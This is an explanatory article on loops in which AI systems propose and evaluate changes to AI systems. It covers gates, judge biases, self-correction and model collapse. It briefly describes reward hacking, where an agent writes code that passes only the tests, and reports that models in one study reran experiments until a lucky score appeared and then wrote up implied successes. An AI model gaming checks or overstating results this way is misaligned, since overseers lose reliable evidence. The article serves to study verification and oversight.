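# Human verification of AI-driven design loops that improve AI systems

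## How AI systems are used to improve AI systems

An improvement loop is a repeated cycle in which an AI system proposes a change to itself or another AI system, an evaluation scores the changed version, and a decision rule keeps or drops the change. The other system may be, for example, the next model a company plans to release. Developers run these loops on prompts, training data, the code that trains models, and models' weights, which are the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves. People used to do nearly all the work in the cycle, but AI agents now do much of it. An agent is a language model that pursues a goal by using tools, observing the results and trying again. People or automated systems must still check whether a change is an improvement, and human verification is the part of this checking that people do.

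In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, and that the result would be an "intelligence explosion". Today the usual term is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build their own successors, each better at building the next. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, writes in *When AI builds itself* that it has not reached that point and that recursive self-improvement is not inevitable, but that it could come before most institutions are ready for it.

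### One turn of the loop

A hypothetical coding agent repairs bugs using a language model that stays fixed. The model runs inside a harness, which is the prompts, tools, memory and code that turn a model into an agent. The agent can edit the harness because it is ordinary text and code. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, calls this the most concrete form of an agent rewriting itself.

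The turn begins with a goal and a metric. The designers want an agent that fixes the bugs users will report next month, with repairs a maintainer would be glad to accept. The true performance of a harness h, written T(h), is how well its agent meets this goal, and nobody can measure it today. The loop therefore relies only on a proxy score, S(h), which is the share of 200 old bug reports for which the agent's repair passes the software project's own tests.

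The next stage is preparing the data. Someone picks the 200 reports and decides which ones the agent may study and which stay hidden from it. In a loop that changes weights, this stage also supplies the training examples, which a model often writes. Repeated training on model output can make a model's own output less varied and less accurate, which researchers call model collapse.

The model or agent that generates changes is called the proposer. In this example, it is the bug-fixing agent itself. The agent reads the logs of its failed repairs, finds that it often submits a repair without rerunning the test that exposed the bug, and adds a rule to its harness that forces the rerun. The edited harness, h′, is the candidate, and the version currently in use, h, is the incumbent.

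In the experiment that follows, both versions attempt the 200 reports, and an evaluator scores each version. An evaluator is anything that turns a candidate into a quality signal, in this case the test suite. Suppose the incumbent repairs 104 bugs and the candidate repairs 112, so that S(h) = 0.52 and S(h′) = 0.56.

The gate is the rule that uses this evidence to decide whether to accept the candidate. A simple gate accepts it if S(h′) ≥ S(h) + δ, where δ is a safety margin. The new harness scored four percentage points higher, so it is accepted with δ = 0 but not with δ = 0.05. The margin matters because a gain of this size may be luck, since each score has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points as an estimate of how often the agent succeeds on bugs of this sort.

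If the candidate passes the gate, it becomes the incumbent and the next turn starts from it, so every later change builds on any bad change that passes. Eventually someone releases the current version to users.

However, S can rise while T stays the same. Suppose the agent adds a different rule to its harness: work out which test will run, and write code that satisfies only that test. The score rises, but the bugs remain. This is reward hacking, raising the proxy score in ways that do not serve the purpose it stands for. The gate in the example cannot detect it, but external validation would. External validation is evidence about a candidate that the proposer cannot write, see or directly optimise, such as results on a batch of new bug reports with tests that the agent cannot access.

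People often confuse external checks with human checks. Testing on the hidden batch of reports is an external check even if no person looks at the result. When an engineer approves the new harness based on the agent's own summary of it, that approval is a human check, but it adds no outside evidence.

Evaluators also differ in what they guarantee. A verifier, such as a proof checker, never accepts a candidate that violates the stated specification. A judge is a learned or prompted model that checks candidates without that guarantee. A test suite is a good verifier for the claim "this code passes these tests" but a much weaker evaluator of the claim "this code fixes the bug". Chen and colleagues rank the signals from formal verifiers down to a model's opinion of its own work, and observe that demonstrated self-improvement is stronger where the signal ranks higher.

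Anthropic runs a real loop much like this each time it releases a model. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make it run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. People fix the goal and the metric beforehand. Claude rewrites the code, runs it, times it and repeats. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 averaged roughly a threefold speed-up, and in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold. Anthropic estimates that a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to reach fourfold. This is close to the easiest case, though, because speed is both what the designers want and what the clock measures, so S and T can differ very little.

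### What a loop can change, and who checks the change

A harness is one of several things a loop can change. The lightest kind of loop revises an output. The model drafts an answer, criticises it and rewrites it, and the improvement lasts only for that task. Edits to a harness last longer because the new prompt or tool remains for the next task. A loop can also change the model's weights, usually by having the model produce its own training data or rewards for a training phase, though some methods also adjust weights for a single session. It can change the evaluator, for instance by training a better judge. Finally, it can change the research process by having agents propose hypotheses, run experiments and search for new algorithms, which may then improve all the other parts.

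Chen and colleagues sort the literature along two axes, the first of which is what the system improves. They group outputs and harness together as improvement during deployment and count 393 papers in that category. Another 340 papers concern training, 318 evaluators, 139 automated research, and 60 theory, limits and safety. Of all the papers, 74% appeared in 2026.

Their second axis is how far the loop has closed, or who validates the improvement. With a human in the loop, a person reviews each change before it takes effect. For example, an engineer reads every edit to the bug-fixer's harness. With a human on the loop, scoring and acceptance are automatic, while people audit outcomes and control release. The engineer might check on Monday how the weekend's edits affected the score, then decide whether to ship. In a closed loop, the new harness goes live without human review.

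Nearly all of the 1,250 papers keep a human on the loop, and the closed-loop row of the survey's grid is sparse throughout. This is stronger evidence about the literature than about practice. The sorting was approximate (keyword rules, with corrections by a single annotator), and about one in seven of the 379 papers added in a second search were off topic by the survey's own estimate. A more important limitation, which Chen and colleagues acknowledge, is that the survey covers loops inside companies only to the extent that the companies publish. Academic experiments also almost always end with researchers looking at the results, which may be enough to count as a human on the loop. The label covers both a researcher who reruns the winning candidate on new data and one who only glances at a chart.

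Who reviews the changes is a separate question from whether the evaluator stays fixed. The survey defines bounded self-refinement as improvement against a fixed, external evaluator. In open-ended recursive self-improvement, the system's criteria or machinery of improvement also change, and no fixed external reference remains. The bug-fixing agent could run unattended for a month and remain bounded, provided that the 200 reports, their tests and the gate stayed the same. If it were allowed to edit the tests or the margin δ, a rising score would no longer have a definite meaning, because the scores at the start and end of the month would measure different things.

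Definitions of "recursive self-improvement" differ. Anthropic defines it by autonomy, as a system designing and developing its own successor without people. The survey defines its open-ended kind by what happens to the evaluator. A system that built its successor unaided but had to pass a fixed examination it could neither see nor alter would be recursively self-improving in Anthropic's sense but bounded in the survey's. According to Chen and colleagues, the safety stakes are concentrated where the two conditions meet, in closed loops that also modify their own evaluators. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, argues in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that, because so much about alignment is uncertain, developers must avoid recursive self-improvement without oversight.

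### How much of AI research is automated

The most quoted figure is Anthropic's report that, as of May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase, up from the low single digits before February 2025. This is little evidence of who decided what to build, and engineers still direct and review much of the work. Anthropic also reports that its engineers merge eight times as much code per day as in 2024, but it thinks this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

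A better measure would cover the whole job, including the parts that produce no code. The research group Epoch AI proposed one in June 2026. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) breaks AI research into more than sixty tasks, from monitoring training runs to keeping large computing clusters healthy, and rates each on a scale from 0 to 5:

| Level | What it means |
|---|---|
| 0, not used | AI adds nothing |
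| 1, marginal | AI is handy now and then for lookups, brainstorming or polishing text |
| 2, assists | AI speeds up parts of the task; a person does most of the driving and reviews everything |
| 3, collaborates | AI does large pieces under close direction; a person makes the decisions and joins the pieces |
| 4, leads | AI does most of the task from a high-level request; a person supervises, corrects course and approves |
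| 5, autonomous | AI does the task from end to end with little or no human involvement |

Epoch AI called its ratings quite subjective and invited others to find better ways of producing them. Three months later, Anthropic adopted the scale for an index of its own work, one of the metrics in its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. In August 2026, about 26% of the company's AI research and development was at level 4, meaning that Claude led the work, up from below 1% in February. None of the work that Anthropic measured reached level 5. Over 90% was at level 3 or higher, so close to two thirds must have been at level 3, where a person still makes the decisions.

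*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet IT之家, describes how Anthropic arrived at these numbers. The company drew about 15,000 tasks from its work records, Slack messages and other documents of July 2026 and grouped them under 542 headings at several levels of detail. Claude investigated how staff carried out the tasks and how much AI took part, and a separate Claude model then assigned the levels of AI involvement. Because the ratings came largely from Claude, the 26% is a judge's estimate in the sense defined above, made by a model of the same family as the one under assessment. The estimate may still be accurate, and a slightly generous grader would not explain so large a jump from under 1% unless the grader's standard also changed. But the figure is internal, and Anthropic says it plans to have outside evaluators, working inside the company, monitor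 metrics of this kind.

Level 4 is also where verification becomes most of the person's work. The scale requires someone to approve the output but doesn't specify how closely they must check it. By August, interactive agents at Anthropic were working six hours for every hour employees worked, and *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) already describes human attention as the bottleneck.

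OpenAI, the developer of the GPT models, describes similar uses of AI but gives no comparable index. Its *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announces an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. Some of these tasks would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's staff still choose what to work on and which findings to follow up, and they decide whether to scale up, halt or release a system. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that the outside evaluator METR estimated improvement at Anthropic on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its previous rate.

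Both companies say that humans still choose the direction of research, but there is some evidence that models are getting better at it. Anthropic collected 129 moments from real sessions in which a researcher had taken a detour, showed models only the work up to that point, and asked for the next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had ended, then compared the model's suggestion with the human's choice. It preferred the model's suggestion 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64% of the time for the best model of April 2026. Because Anthropic selected moments where the human choice had room for improvement, these percentages measure progress between models and are not evidence that Claude has better judgement than its users.

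Whole research projects are a harder test, and the results are mixed. In April 2026 Anthropic had a group of Claude agents research whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, a problem in AI safety. The score ran from the weak supervisor's performance alone to the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of that gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97% over 800 cumulative hours, at a computing cost of about $18,000. The agents designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric. Anthropic also reports that the result did not carry over cleanly to production-scale models.

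In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) set a task closer to open research. They gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 GPU-hours each to invent a training technique as good as one from a recent human paper that neither model had seen. Fable 5's technique brought no improvement. Sol's achieved 35% of the paper's gain on a generous reading, or 15% after adjusting for how much it slowed training, and even that seems to have come from copying older methods. Newer models, which had probably seen the paper in training, still fell short of its result, which suggests that implementing ideas is a bottleneck as well as coming up with them. Fable 5 and Sol also repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance. A gate that accepts any higher score, without requiring a margin, has the same weakness. Both models' write-ups implied success, and the researchers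 had to check every result themselves.

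## What different kinds of check can establish

The chance that an accepted change is a real improvement depends on how often the gate accepts changes that improve nothing, and on how rare real improvements are among the proposals. Suppose an agent proposes 100 changes to the bug-fixing harness, 10 of which are real improvements, and the gate accepts nine of those 10. If it also accepts 20% of the other 90, that adds 18 changes, and a third of the 27 accepted changes are real improvements. If it accepts 2% of the other 90, that adds about two, and about five in six accepted changes are real improvements.

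In general, let p be the share of proposals that are real improvements, α the share of those that the gate accepts, and β the share of the rest that it accepts. The share of accepted changes that are real is then

pα / (pα + (1 − p)β).

When p is small, β matters far more than α. With β at 20%, a gate that caught all ten real improvements instead of nine would raise the share of accepted changes that are real improvements only from 33% to 36%. A gate that caught just 45% of them but had a β of 2% would raise it to 71%. As a system gets better and the easy improvements run out, p probably falls. At p = 2%, even a gate with α = 90% and β = 2% accepts slightly more false improvements than real ones.

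*The Verifier is the Curriculum* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect in a real loop. A model wrote small video games, a gate selected some of them, and the researchers trained the model on the selection. A lenient gate, which only opened the game's files in the game engine and quit, accepted 887 of 888 games. Only 73 of those also passed a strict gate, which required the game to launch without errors. On types of game the model had not trained on, one round of training on games that passed the strict gate raised the share that launched from 8.8% to 13.6%. Training on the same number of games from the lenient gate produced no gain (8.6%).

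The same researchers then used programming problems to separate the two kinds of error. Hiding three quarters of the correct solutions from the training set lowered performance by only 0.03 percentage points. Including wrong solutions did more harm. The gain from training was 7.4 points when every solution was correct, but 3.6 points when half were. This asymmetry applies to training by imitation, and only while enough good examples are left. Under reinforcement learning, wrongly rejecting correct solutions also did harm, because training pushed the model away from them.

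The main thing to know about an evaluator is which changes can pass it without being improvements. Chen and colleagues propose a hierarchy in which more reliable evaluators can assess fewer things, and the least reliable can assess almost anything.

| Evaluator | What it takes in | What a pass establishes | What it leaves open | What it can cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | A formal statement and a proof of it | The statement holds as written | Whether the statement captures what people wanted | Mathematics, and software with a formal specification |
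| Execution and tests | A program, some inputs and the expected results | The program behaved correctly on those inputs | All other inputs, and any quality without a test | Anything that runs and has a measurable result |
| Learned judge | One or more answers, with instructions for judging | This model, given this prompt, rated the answer highly | Whether the answer really is better | Almost anything in text or images |
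| The model's own confidence or self-critique | The model's own answer | The model found no fault in its answer | Every error that the model does not recognise | Anything the model can attempt |

Chen and colleagues describe the link between a loop's place in this hierarchy and its success as a qualitative pattern, not a measured law. The ranking also assumes that someone has chosen the right thing to check, but a loop can have an excellent evaluator for a goal that no longer matters.

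### Proofs and tests

A proof checker confirms that each step of a proof follows from the rules of a formal system. Unless the checker has bugs, only a valid proof can pass, regardless of who wrote it, whether they were trying to cheat, or whether they studied the checker in advance. β is therefore zero for the property in the stated specification, and theorem-proving loops can run for many rounds without accepting a false theorem.

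The weak point of a formal proof is the statement being proved, which may omit something the program needs to do. Suppose a specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies it, and a proof checker will rightly accept a proof of this. A better specification also requires the output to contain the same items as the input, but a program that takes a year to finish could still satisfy it. Someone who knows what the program is for has to notice these omissions.

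For most changes to AI systems, nobody can write a formal statement of what a proof would have to show. For example, "this harness is more useful to programmers" has no formal definition. A proof can still cover parts of the work, such as showing that a faster version of a routine always returns the same results as the old one. AI has made such proofs about software much easier to produce.

Tests only require that someone can run the candidate and say what should happen, which is possible for most programming and for any model with a benchmark score. That was enough for AlphaEvolve, Google's coding agent, to discover better algorithms by evolving programs against automatic scores. If the test itself is sound, a failure is a counterexample that proves the program is wrong, while a pass shows only that the program worked on the inputs tested.

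The video games show how much room this leaves. Over three rounds behind the strict gate, the number that launched rose from about 9 to 42 in every 100. Zhou and colleagues also used a judge that played no part in the training to count the games that both launched and matched the written brief. That number rose from 5 to 14. The loop improved the games, but it improved what the gate measured much faster, so the share of launched games that matched their brief fell from more than half to about a third.

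It also matters who writes the tests. Chen and colleagues describe work on models that write both code and its tests, where the tests tend to share the code's mistakes. Passing such a test adds little evidence beyond the model's own assessment of its code, even though the code actually ran.

### Models as judges

Developers have no test for many of the qualities they want, such as whether an explanation is clear or a research plan is sound. Instead, they usually have a language model compare two answers and pick the better one. On MT-Bench, a set of chat answers that human experts have compared, current models used this way agree with the experts 79% to 85% of the time.

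Some of that agreement is luck. Cohen's κ corrects for it:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement to expect by chance, given how often each side gives each verdict. A κ of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is no better than chance. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, collected about 541,000 judgments from 21 models and found that the best κ on MT-Bench was only 0.51. Ties probably account for part of the drop, since the raw percentages leave out pairs that the experts called equal. With two equally common verdicts, 85% agreement would give a κ of 0.70.

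The choice of task makes a bigger difference. On JudgeBench, where one answer is objectively correct, κ ranged from 0.27 for the weakest judge to 0.88 for the strongest. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of 21 judges on MT-Bench but twentieth on JudgeBench. A developer therefore learns little about how well a model judges code from how well it judges chat.

Repeating a judgment doesn't reveal a systematic bias. Two of the judges that Norman and colleagues tested were highly consistent from run to run but still favoured answers because of their position. One of them, Qwen 3 8B, chose the same position about 69% of the time, although every pair appeared in both orders.

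*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) described three biases in language models used as judges: position bias, a preference for longer answers, and a preference for the judge's own answers, though its data could not show whether the third was real. Position bias has since faded in some newer judges. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) ran nine kinds of bias test on five language models of 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, and found that swapping the order of the answers hardly changed the models' verdicts.

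Estimates of length bias depend on how researchers measure it. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between length and verdict in any of their 21 judges. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested judges on pairs in which one answer was an expanded version of the other. On its scale, where positive numbers mean a preference for the longer answer, Llama 3.3 70B scored +0.44, Gemini 2.5 Pro +0.40 and Claude Sonnet 4 −0.12. All three were also among the 21 judges in Norman and colleagues' larger study, so a judge can apparently ignore length in ordinary answers and still respond to deliberate padding. Deliberate padding is more worrying for an improvement loop, because a proposer can learn to produce it.

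A judge's preference for its own output poses a different problem, because the proposer and the judge often come from the same model family. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) still finds this preference in models that judge images as well as text. In *Judging the Judges*, preferences between families varied by judge, and judges did not always favour their own family.

Loops that score thousands of candidates also give their designers a reason to use cheap judges. Lukassen and colleagues tested eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each option instead of writing text. They cost about a 37th as much as the 2026 language models. All eight changed verdicts when the order of the answers was swapped. Rewriting the better answer in an emotional tone cut a typical model's accuracy from 99% to 42%. Good calibration on ordinary pairs, where a model's probabilities match how often it is right,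 did not protect against these failures.

Judging research is harder still. Chen and colleagues present SoundnessBench, a set of 1,099 research proposals reconstructed from conference submissions and paired with the human reviewers' soundness scores. Twelve frontier models consistently overrated the proposals' soundness. For a gate, overrating is the more harmful direction of error because it raises β.

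### When a model can check its own answers

The easiest evaluator to use is the model that produced the answer. It can state its confidence, answer several times to see whether the answers agree, or criticise its own draft. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that these methods measure the model's internal state, not whether the answer is true. If a model has learned a consistent mistake in training, every sample will repeat it, so the answers will all agree even though they are wrong. The paper cites survey evidence that when models give ranges with a stated confidence of 99%, the ranges contain the true answer only 65% of the time.

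A badly calibrated check can still carry some information, however. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, define a quantity that captures how much. Let f be a model that generates answers, and let J(f) be their average quality. A model g gives each answer a score, û_g, and a function w turns the score into a weight. The simplest w drops every answer below some threshold and keeps the rest. Write f[w(û_g)] for the generator's answers after this reweighting. The generation-verification gap is then

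gap(f, g) = J(f[w(û_g)]) − J(f).

The gap is how much better the answers get when g selects among them. In self-improvement, f and g are the same model. If the model then trains on the selected answers, its quality rises by at least the gap minus whatever the training fails to reproduce.

If answers are either right or wrong, the gap on a single question is the share of right answers among those the model keeps minus the share among all its answers, which is the base-rate calculation again. Suppose a model is right 40% of the time and keeps 80% of its right answers but only 40% of its wrong ones. About 57% of the kept answers are right, so the gap is 17 points. If the model keeps 60% of both its right and wrong answers, the gap is zero.

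To improve itself, a model needs to keep its right answers more often than its wrong ones. This condition is often summarised as the model judging answers better than it produces them, which is slightly misleading. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time, and keeps 70% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones. It judges correctly only 70% of the time, but about 95% of the answers it keeps are right.

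Song and colleagues measured the gap in open models of up to 72 billion parameters and found several situations in which it disappears. By definition, there is no gap when a model always gives the same answer, because there is nothing to select. The gap also disappears on factual questions, because a model that lacks a fact can't identify the correct answer either. The largest Qwen-2 model answered 41% of a set of trivia questions correctly, and selecting among its own answers changed that figure by less than one percentage point.

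Small models often had no gap even on tasks where checking looks easy, since the model still has to check correctly. On four-by-four sudoku puzzles, Qwen-2 models of up to 7 billion parameters gained nothing from checking their own solutions, while the 72-billion-parameter model gained 17 points from a starting accuracy of 9%.

The gap also shrinks with repeated self-training. On grade-school maths problems, it fell nearly to zero after two or three rounds, at about the same speed in models of every size. When one model checked another, the gap was larger with a stronger checker and smaller with a stronger generator, whose mistakes were harder to spot. So an evaluator that works today may become less useful as the proposer improves, even if nobody tries to exploit it.

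Combining checks helped somewhat. Three ways of prompting the 72-billion-parameter model to assess its answers each produced a gap of 2.1 to 2.5 points, and keeping only the answers that passed all three produced a gap of 3.7 points. The methods made partly different mistakes, although they all used the same model.

### What happens when a model revises its own work

A model can use self-assessment to rewrite an answer as well as to select among several. Several early papers reported that models reason better after criticising their own drafts. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) attributed some of these gains to experimenters using the correct answers to decide when to stop revising. The model kept every right answer and got another try at each wrong one. Without this help, GPT-4's accuracy on a sample of grade-school maths problems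 fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round of self-correction and 89.0% after two.

Their explanation was that the models could not distinguish correct reasoning from incorrect reasoning in their own answers, and that asking them to look for problems made them more likely to change correct answers. Debate between copies of a model didn't solve this. It raised accuracy to 83.0% using nine responses, but a simple majority vote over nine independent answers reached 88.2%.

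Those models are long out of date, but there is a more general reason why revision can hurt. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, writes the change in accuracy as

Δ = (1 − A)R − AH,

where A is the initial accuracy, R is the share of wrong answers that revision repairs, and H is the share of right answers that it spoils. A model that starts at 95% and repairs half its errors loses accuracy if it spoils more than 2.6% of its right answers. A weak model can afford to be careless: Llama-3.1-8B spoiled 19% of its right answers on the maths problems and still rose from 17% to 43%. If R and H stay the same, self-revision therefore becomes less useful as a model gets better.

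Zhang tested revision on 29 open models. Revision lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 cases on reading comprehension, 10 of 28 on maths and 9 of 26 on causal reasoning. Revising selectively sometimes helped a lot. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on reading comprehension fell from 81% to 72% when it revised every answer, but rose to 86% when a small classifier chose which answers to revise. The classifier was trained on examples with known correct answers, so the improvement depended on outside information. Zhang treats these results as exploratory.

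Unaided revision works well on some tasks. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, tested five models on satisfiability problems, in which the model must find true-or-false values that make a logical formula true. All five improved, with Claude Haiku 4.5 going from 76% to 94% and Mistral Large from 35% to 65%. Revision turned at most 2.1% of answers from right to wrong, compared with up to 13% on multiple-choice reasoning questions. This is probably because the model can test its answer by substituting the values into the formula and checking whether each part is true. That test requires no outside feedback, yet its criterion does not depend on what the model believes.

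*Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) also found gains from correction both with and without outside sources, and the gains with outside sources were more stable. Together, the later studies show that the 2023 conclusion was too broad, because self-correction can help, especially when the model starts out weak or can check its answer against explicit constraints.

In *The Mirror Loop*, DeVilling (2025) had three models criticise and rewrite their own answers for ten rounds on arithmetic, code, explanation and reflection tasks. In the half of the 144 sequences where the models received no outside information, "informational change" fell by 55%, from 0.193 in the early rounds to 0.087 in rounds six and seven. In the other half, the models received one outside check at round three, such as a calculation or a factual check, and informational change then rebounded by 28%.

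This result is weaker evidence than Chen and colleagues suggest when they treat it as a direct measurement of the bottom of their hierarchy. DeVilling measures informational change by edit distance, or how much of the text differs from one round to the next. Little change can also mean that a model has found the right answer and stopped changing it. DeVilling does report that accuracy on arithmetic and code stayed flat or fell slightly without outside checks, and that the pattern persisted among answers with room to improve, which supports the claim that the models were mostly rephrasing. However, the rebound was in the amount of rewriting, and DeVilling gives no matching figure for accuracy. All three models were also small and from the GPT-4o-mini generation.

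*Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) reports the result that is hardest to reconcile with the need for outside checks. The researchers sampled one solution from a model for each of about 10,000 programming problems, then trained the model on those solutions. They removed only empty answers and one-line stubs, and nobody ran the code. Qwen3-30B-Instruct's score on LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of programming problems, still rose from 42.4% to 55.3%.

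The researchers explain the result by how a model picks its next word. At some points in a program, only one continuation is correct, and choosing any other is an error. At others, such as the choice of algorithm, several continuations are good and variety helps. Temperature, the usual setting for randomness, applies equally to both, so it is always a compromise. Training on samples with the unlikely words cut off removed more of the bad options at the first kind of point while keeping variety at the second. Adjusting the original model's temperature could not reproduce this, and its score stayed between 41.3% and 43.5%.

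On this account, the model gained better access to abilities it already had but learned nothing new about which programs are correct, so the result doesn't contradict the finding that selection needs an informative check. *Self-Verified Distillation* (2026) instead has the model filter its solutions before training on them. Chen and colleagues report that this improved the model's performance in maths, science and coding without correct answers or tools, as one would expect wherever the generation-verification gap is positive.

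A developer cannot tell from either method alone whether it has worked. The Apple team that developed the unfiltered method compared temperature settings by their LiveCodeBench scores. One model the team trained, GPT-OSS-20B, improved on its first attempts at an older set of problems but did slightly worse when allowed five attempts, and the team could detect this mixed result only by running the benchmark's tests.

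## Why models trained on their own output degrade

The Apple team trained each model on its own solutions only once. An improvement loop may do this many times, with each model learning from the previous model's text. Errors too small to matter in one round can then add up. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov et al., 2024) describes two stages of the resulting model collapse. The models first lose rare cases. Later, their output has little variety and hardly resembles the original data.

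### How rare cases disappear

*RAG Collapse* (2026) illustrates the first stage with a die. In ten rolls of a fair die, there is about a 16% chance that no 2 comes up, and a 73% chance that at least one of the six faces is missing. A new die built to match those ten rolls would give any missing face a probability of zero. Later dice built the same way could not bring that face back, because each would be matched to rolls of a die without it.

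Training data contains many kinds of examples, most of them rare. If one program in 10,000 contains a particular kind of bug, a sample of 5,000 programs has a 61% chance of including none with that bug. A language model usually still assigns unseen cases some small probability, so it loses them gradually rather than all at once.

*Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) calculates how fast words disappear if each model exactly reproduces the word frequencies in its training sample. By its formula, a word that occurs once in the original data has about a 27% chance of surviving five generations, while a word that occurs 100 times is almost certain to survive.

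The spread of the data also shrinks. The simplest case is a model that is just a normal distribution, with mean μ and variance σ². Draw n samples from it, x₁ to xₙ, and call their average x̄. Maximum likelihood chooses the parameters that make the samples most probable. It gives the next model a mean of x̄ and a variance of

s² = (1/n) Σ(xᵢ − x̄)².

This tends to be too small, because the samples lie closer to their own average than to the true mean. The exact relation is

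Σ(xᵢ − μ)² = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² + n(x̄ − μ)².

The left-hand side has an expected value of nσ². The last term has an expected value of σ², because the average of n samples has variance σ²/n. That leaves (n − 1)σ² for the middle term, so

E[s²] = ((n − 1)/n) σ².

Each generation multiplies the expected variance by (n − 1)/n. With n = 100, about 37% of the variance (0.99¹⁰⁰) is expected to remain after 100 generations. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, derive the same factor for the chance that two random draws differ when the data are categories such as words.

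Statisticians usually correct the bias by dividing by n − 1 instead of n. The expected variance then stays constant, but Suresh and colleagues show that the actual variance still goes to zero with probability 1. Both can be true because the changes multiply. Suppose each generation either halves the variance or raises it by half, with equal probability. The average factor is 1, but one change of each kind leaves only 75% of the variance. Over many generations, the variance shrinks toward zero in almost every chain of models, while a few chains with enormous variance keep the average up.

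In this simple case, collapse takes on the order of n generations, so with millions of samples per generation, sampling error alone would ruin a model very slowly. Real models degrade within a few rounds, so other errors must matter too. Shumailov and colleagues name two. A model may be unable to represent the data (a single bell curve cannot fit two separate peaks), and training may fail to find the best fit. *ForTIFAI* (2025) adds that common ways of generating text favour likely sequences, so even a perfect model's output would over-represent what is already common. Larger samples do not fix any of these three errors.

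Shumailov and colleagues trained OPT-125m, a language model with 125 million parameters, on Wikipedia text. They had it continue passages from that text, trained the next model on the continuations, and repeated the process. Perplexity on real text, which is lower when a model predicts the text better, rose from 20 to 28. The models increasingly wrote what the original model would have found most likely, but they also made errors that it would never have made. By the ninth generation, a prompt about church architecture produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. The models performed even worse when the researchers discouraged repetition.

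### Keeping original data and filtering new data

A second version of the experiment included a random 10% of the original data in every generation's training set, and performance fell only slightly. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of keeping all the earlier data. They trained language models of 9 to 125 million parameters on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. Each model wrote a new collection of the same size, and a fresh model then trained either on the new stories alone or on all the stories so far. The error on test stories rose from generation to generation when new data replaced old, but stayed level or fell when data accumulated. The larger training set did not explain the difference, because purely synthetic datasets that grew at the same rate still led to worse models.

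For linear models, the researchers proved why accumulation works. When new data replaces the old, every generation adds a similar amount of error, so the total grows in proportion to the number of generations. When new data is added to the old, generation i supplies only 1/i of the data and the error it adds shrinks as 1/i², so the total stays finite however many generations there are. According to *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025), several other works also found that adding to the original data keeps the error bounded.

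This remedy assumes that the developer still has all the original data and can train on a set that grows every round. It only stops errors from building up, and does not make the model better than the original data would. It also does not always work fully. In image models trained on faces, the error still rose slowly with accumulation, and details such as glasses disappeared. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the "real" stories in the language experiment, so the data that stabilised the loop came from outside it but not from people.

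The other remedy is to filter the model's output. Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, trained a small model to compute the eigenvalues of matrices, which are numbers a computer can check exactly. The model's single best guess was right 20.2% of the time. When it produced 50 candidates for each matrix, at least one was right 60.4% of the time, but the model was poor at picking it out, since the candidate it rated most probable was right only 19.2% of the time.

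The researchers also worked out how good a filter must be. Let e be the share of wrong answers in the synthetic data and, as with a gate, let α and β be the shares of right and wrong answers that the filter keeps. Training on the filtered data succeeds if

e < 1 / (1 + β/α),

which is the same as saying that most of the answers that pass are right. A filter that keeps 80% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones can therefore cope with data in which up to two thirds of the answers are wrong. Above the threshold, the new model learns the opposite of the truth.

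A result this sharp depends on strong assumptions: two possible answers per question, unlimited data, and one round of retraining. The questions also come from the real distribution and only the answers are synthetic, so the model can't narrow the range of questions as it could in a loop that generates both. In practice, the strongest model isn't always the best filter. When Feng and colleagues retrained Llama 2 on its own news summaries, selecting the summaries with Llama 2 worked better than selecting them with the newer Llama 3. A filter has to separate the good answers of a specific generator from its bad ones, and general ability doesn't guarantee that.

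### When a model reviews its own training data

A coding model could train on programs that it wrote and approved itself. *When AI Reviews Its Own Code* (Song, Cai and Zhao, 2026) compared this with no review and with simple, fixed checks. The study used four open models with 1.1 to 7 billion parameters. In each of five rounds, a model wrote programs for a fixed set of prompts, a filter selected 5,000 of the programs, and the model trained on those.

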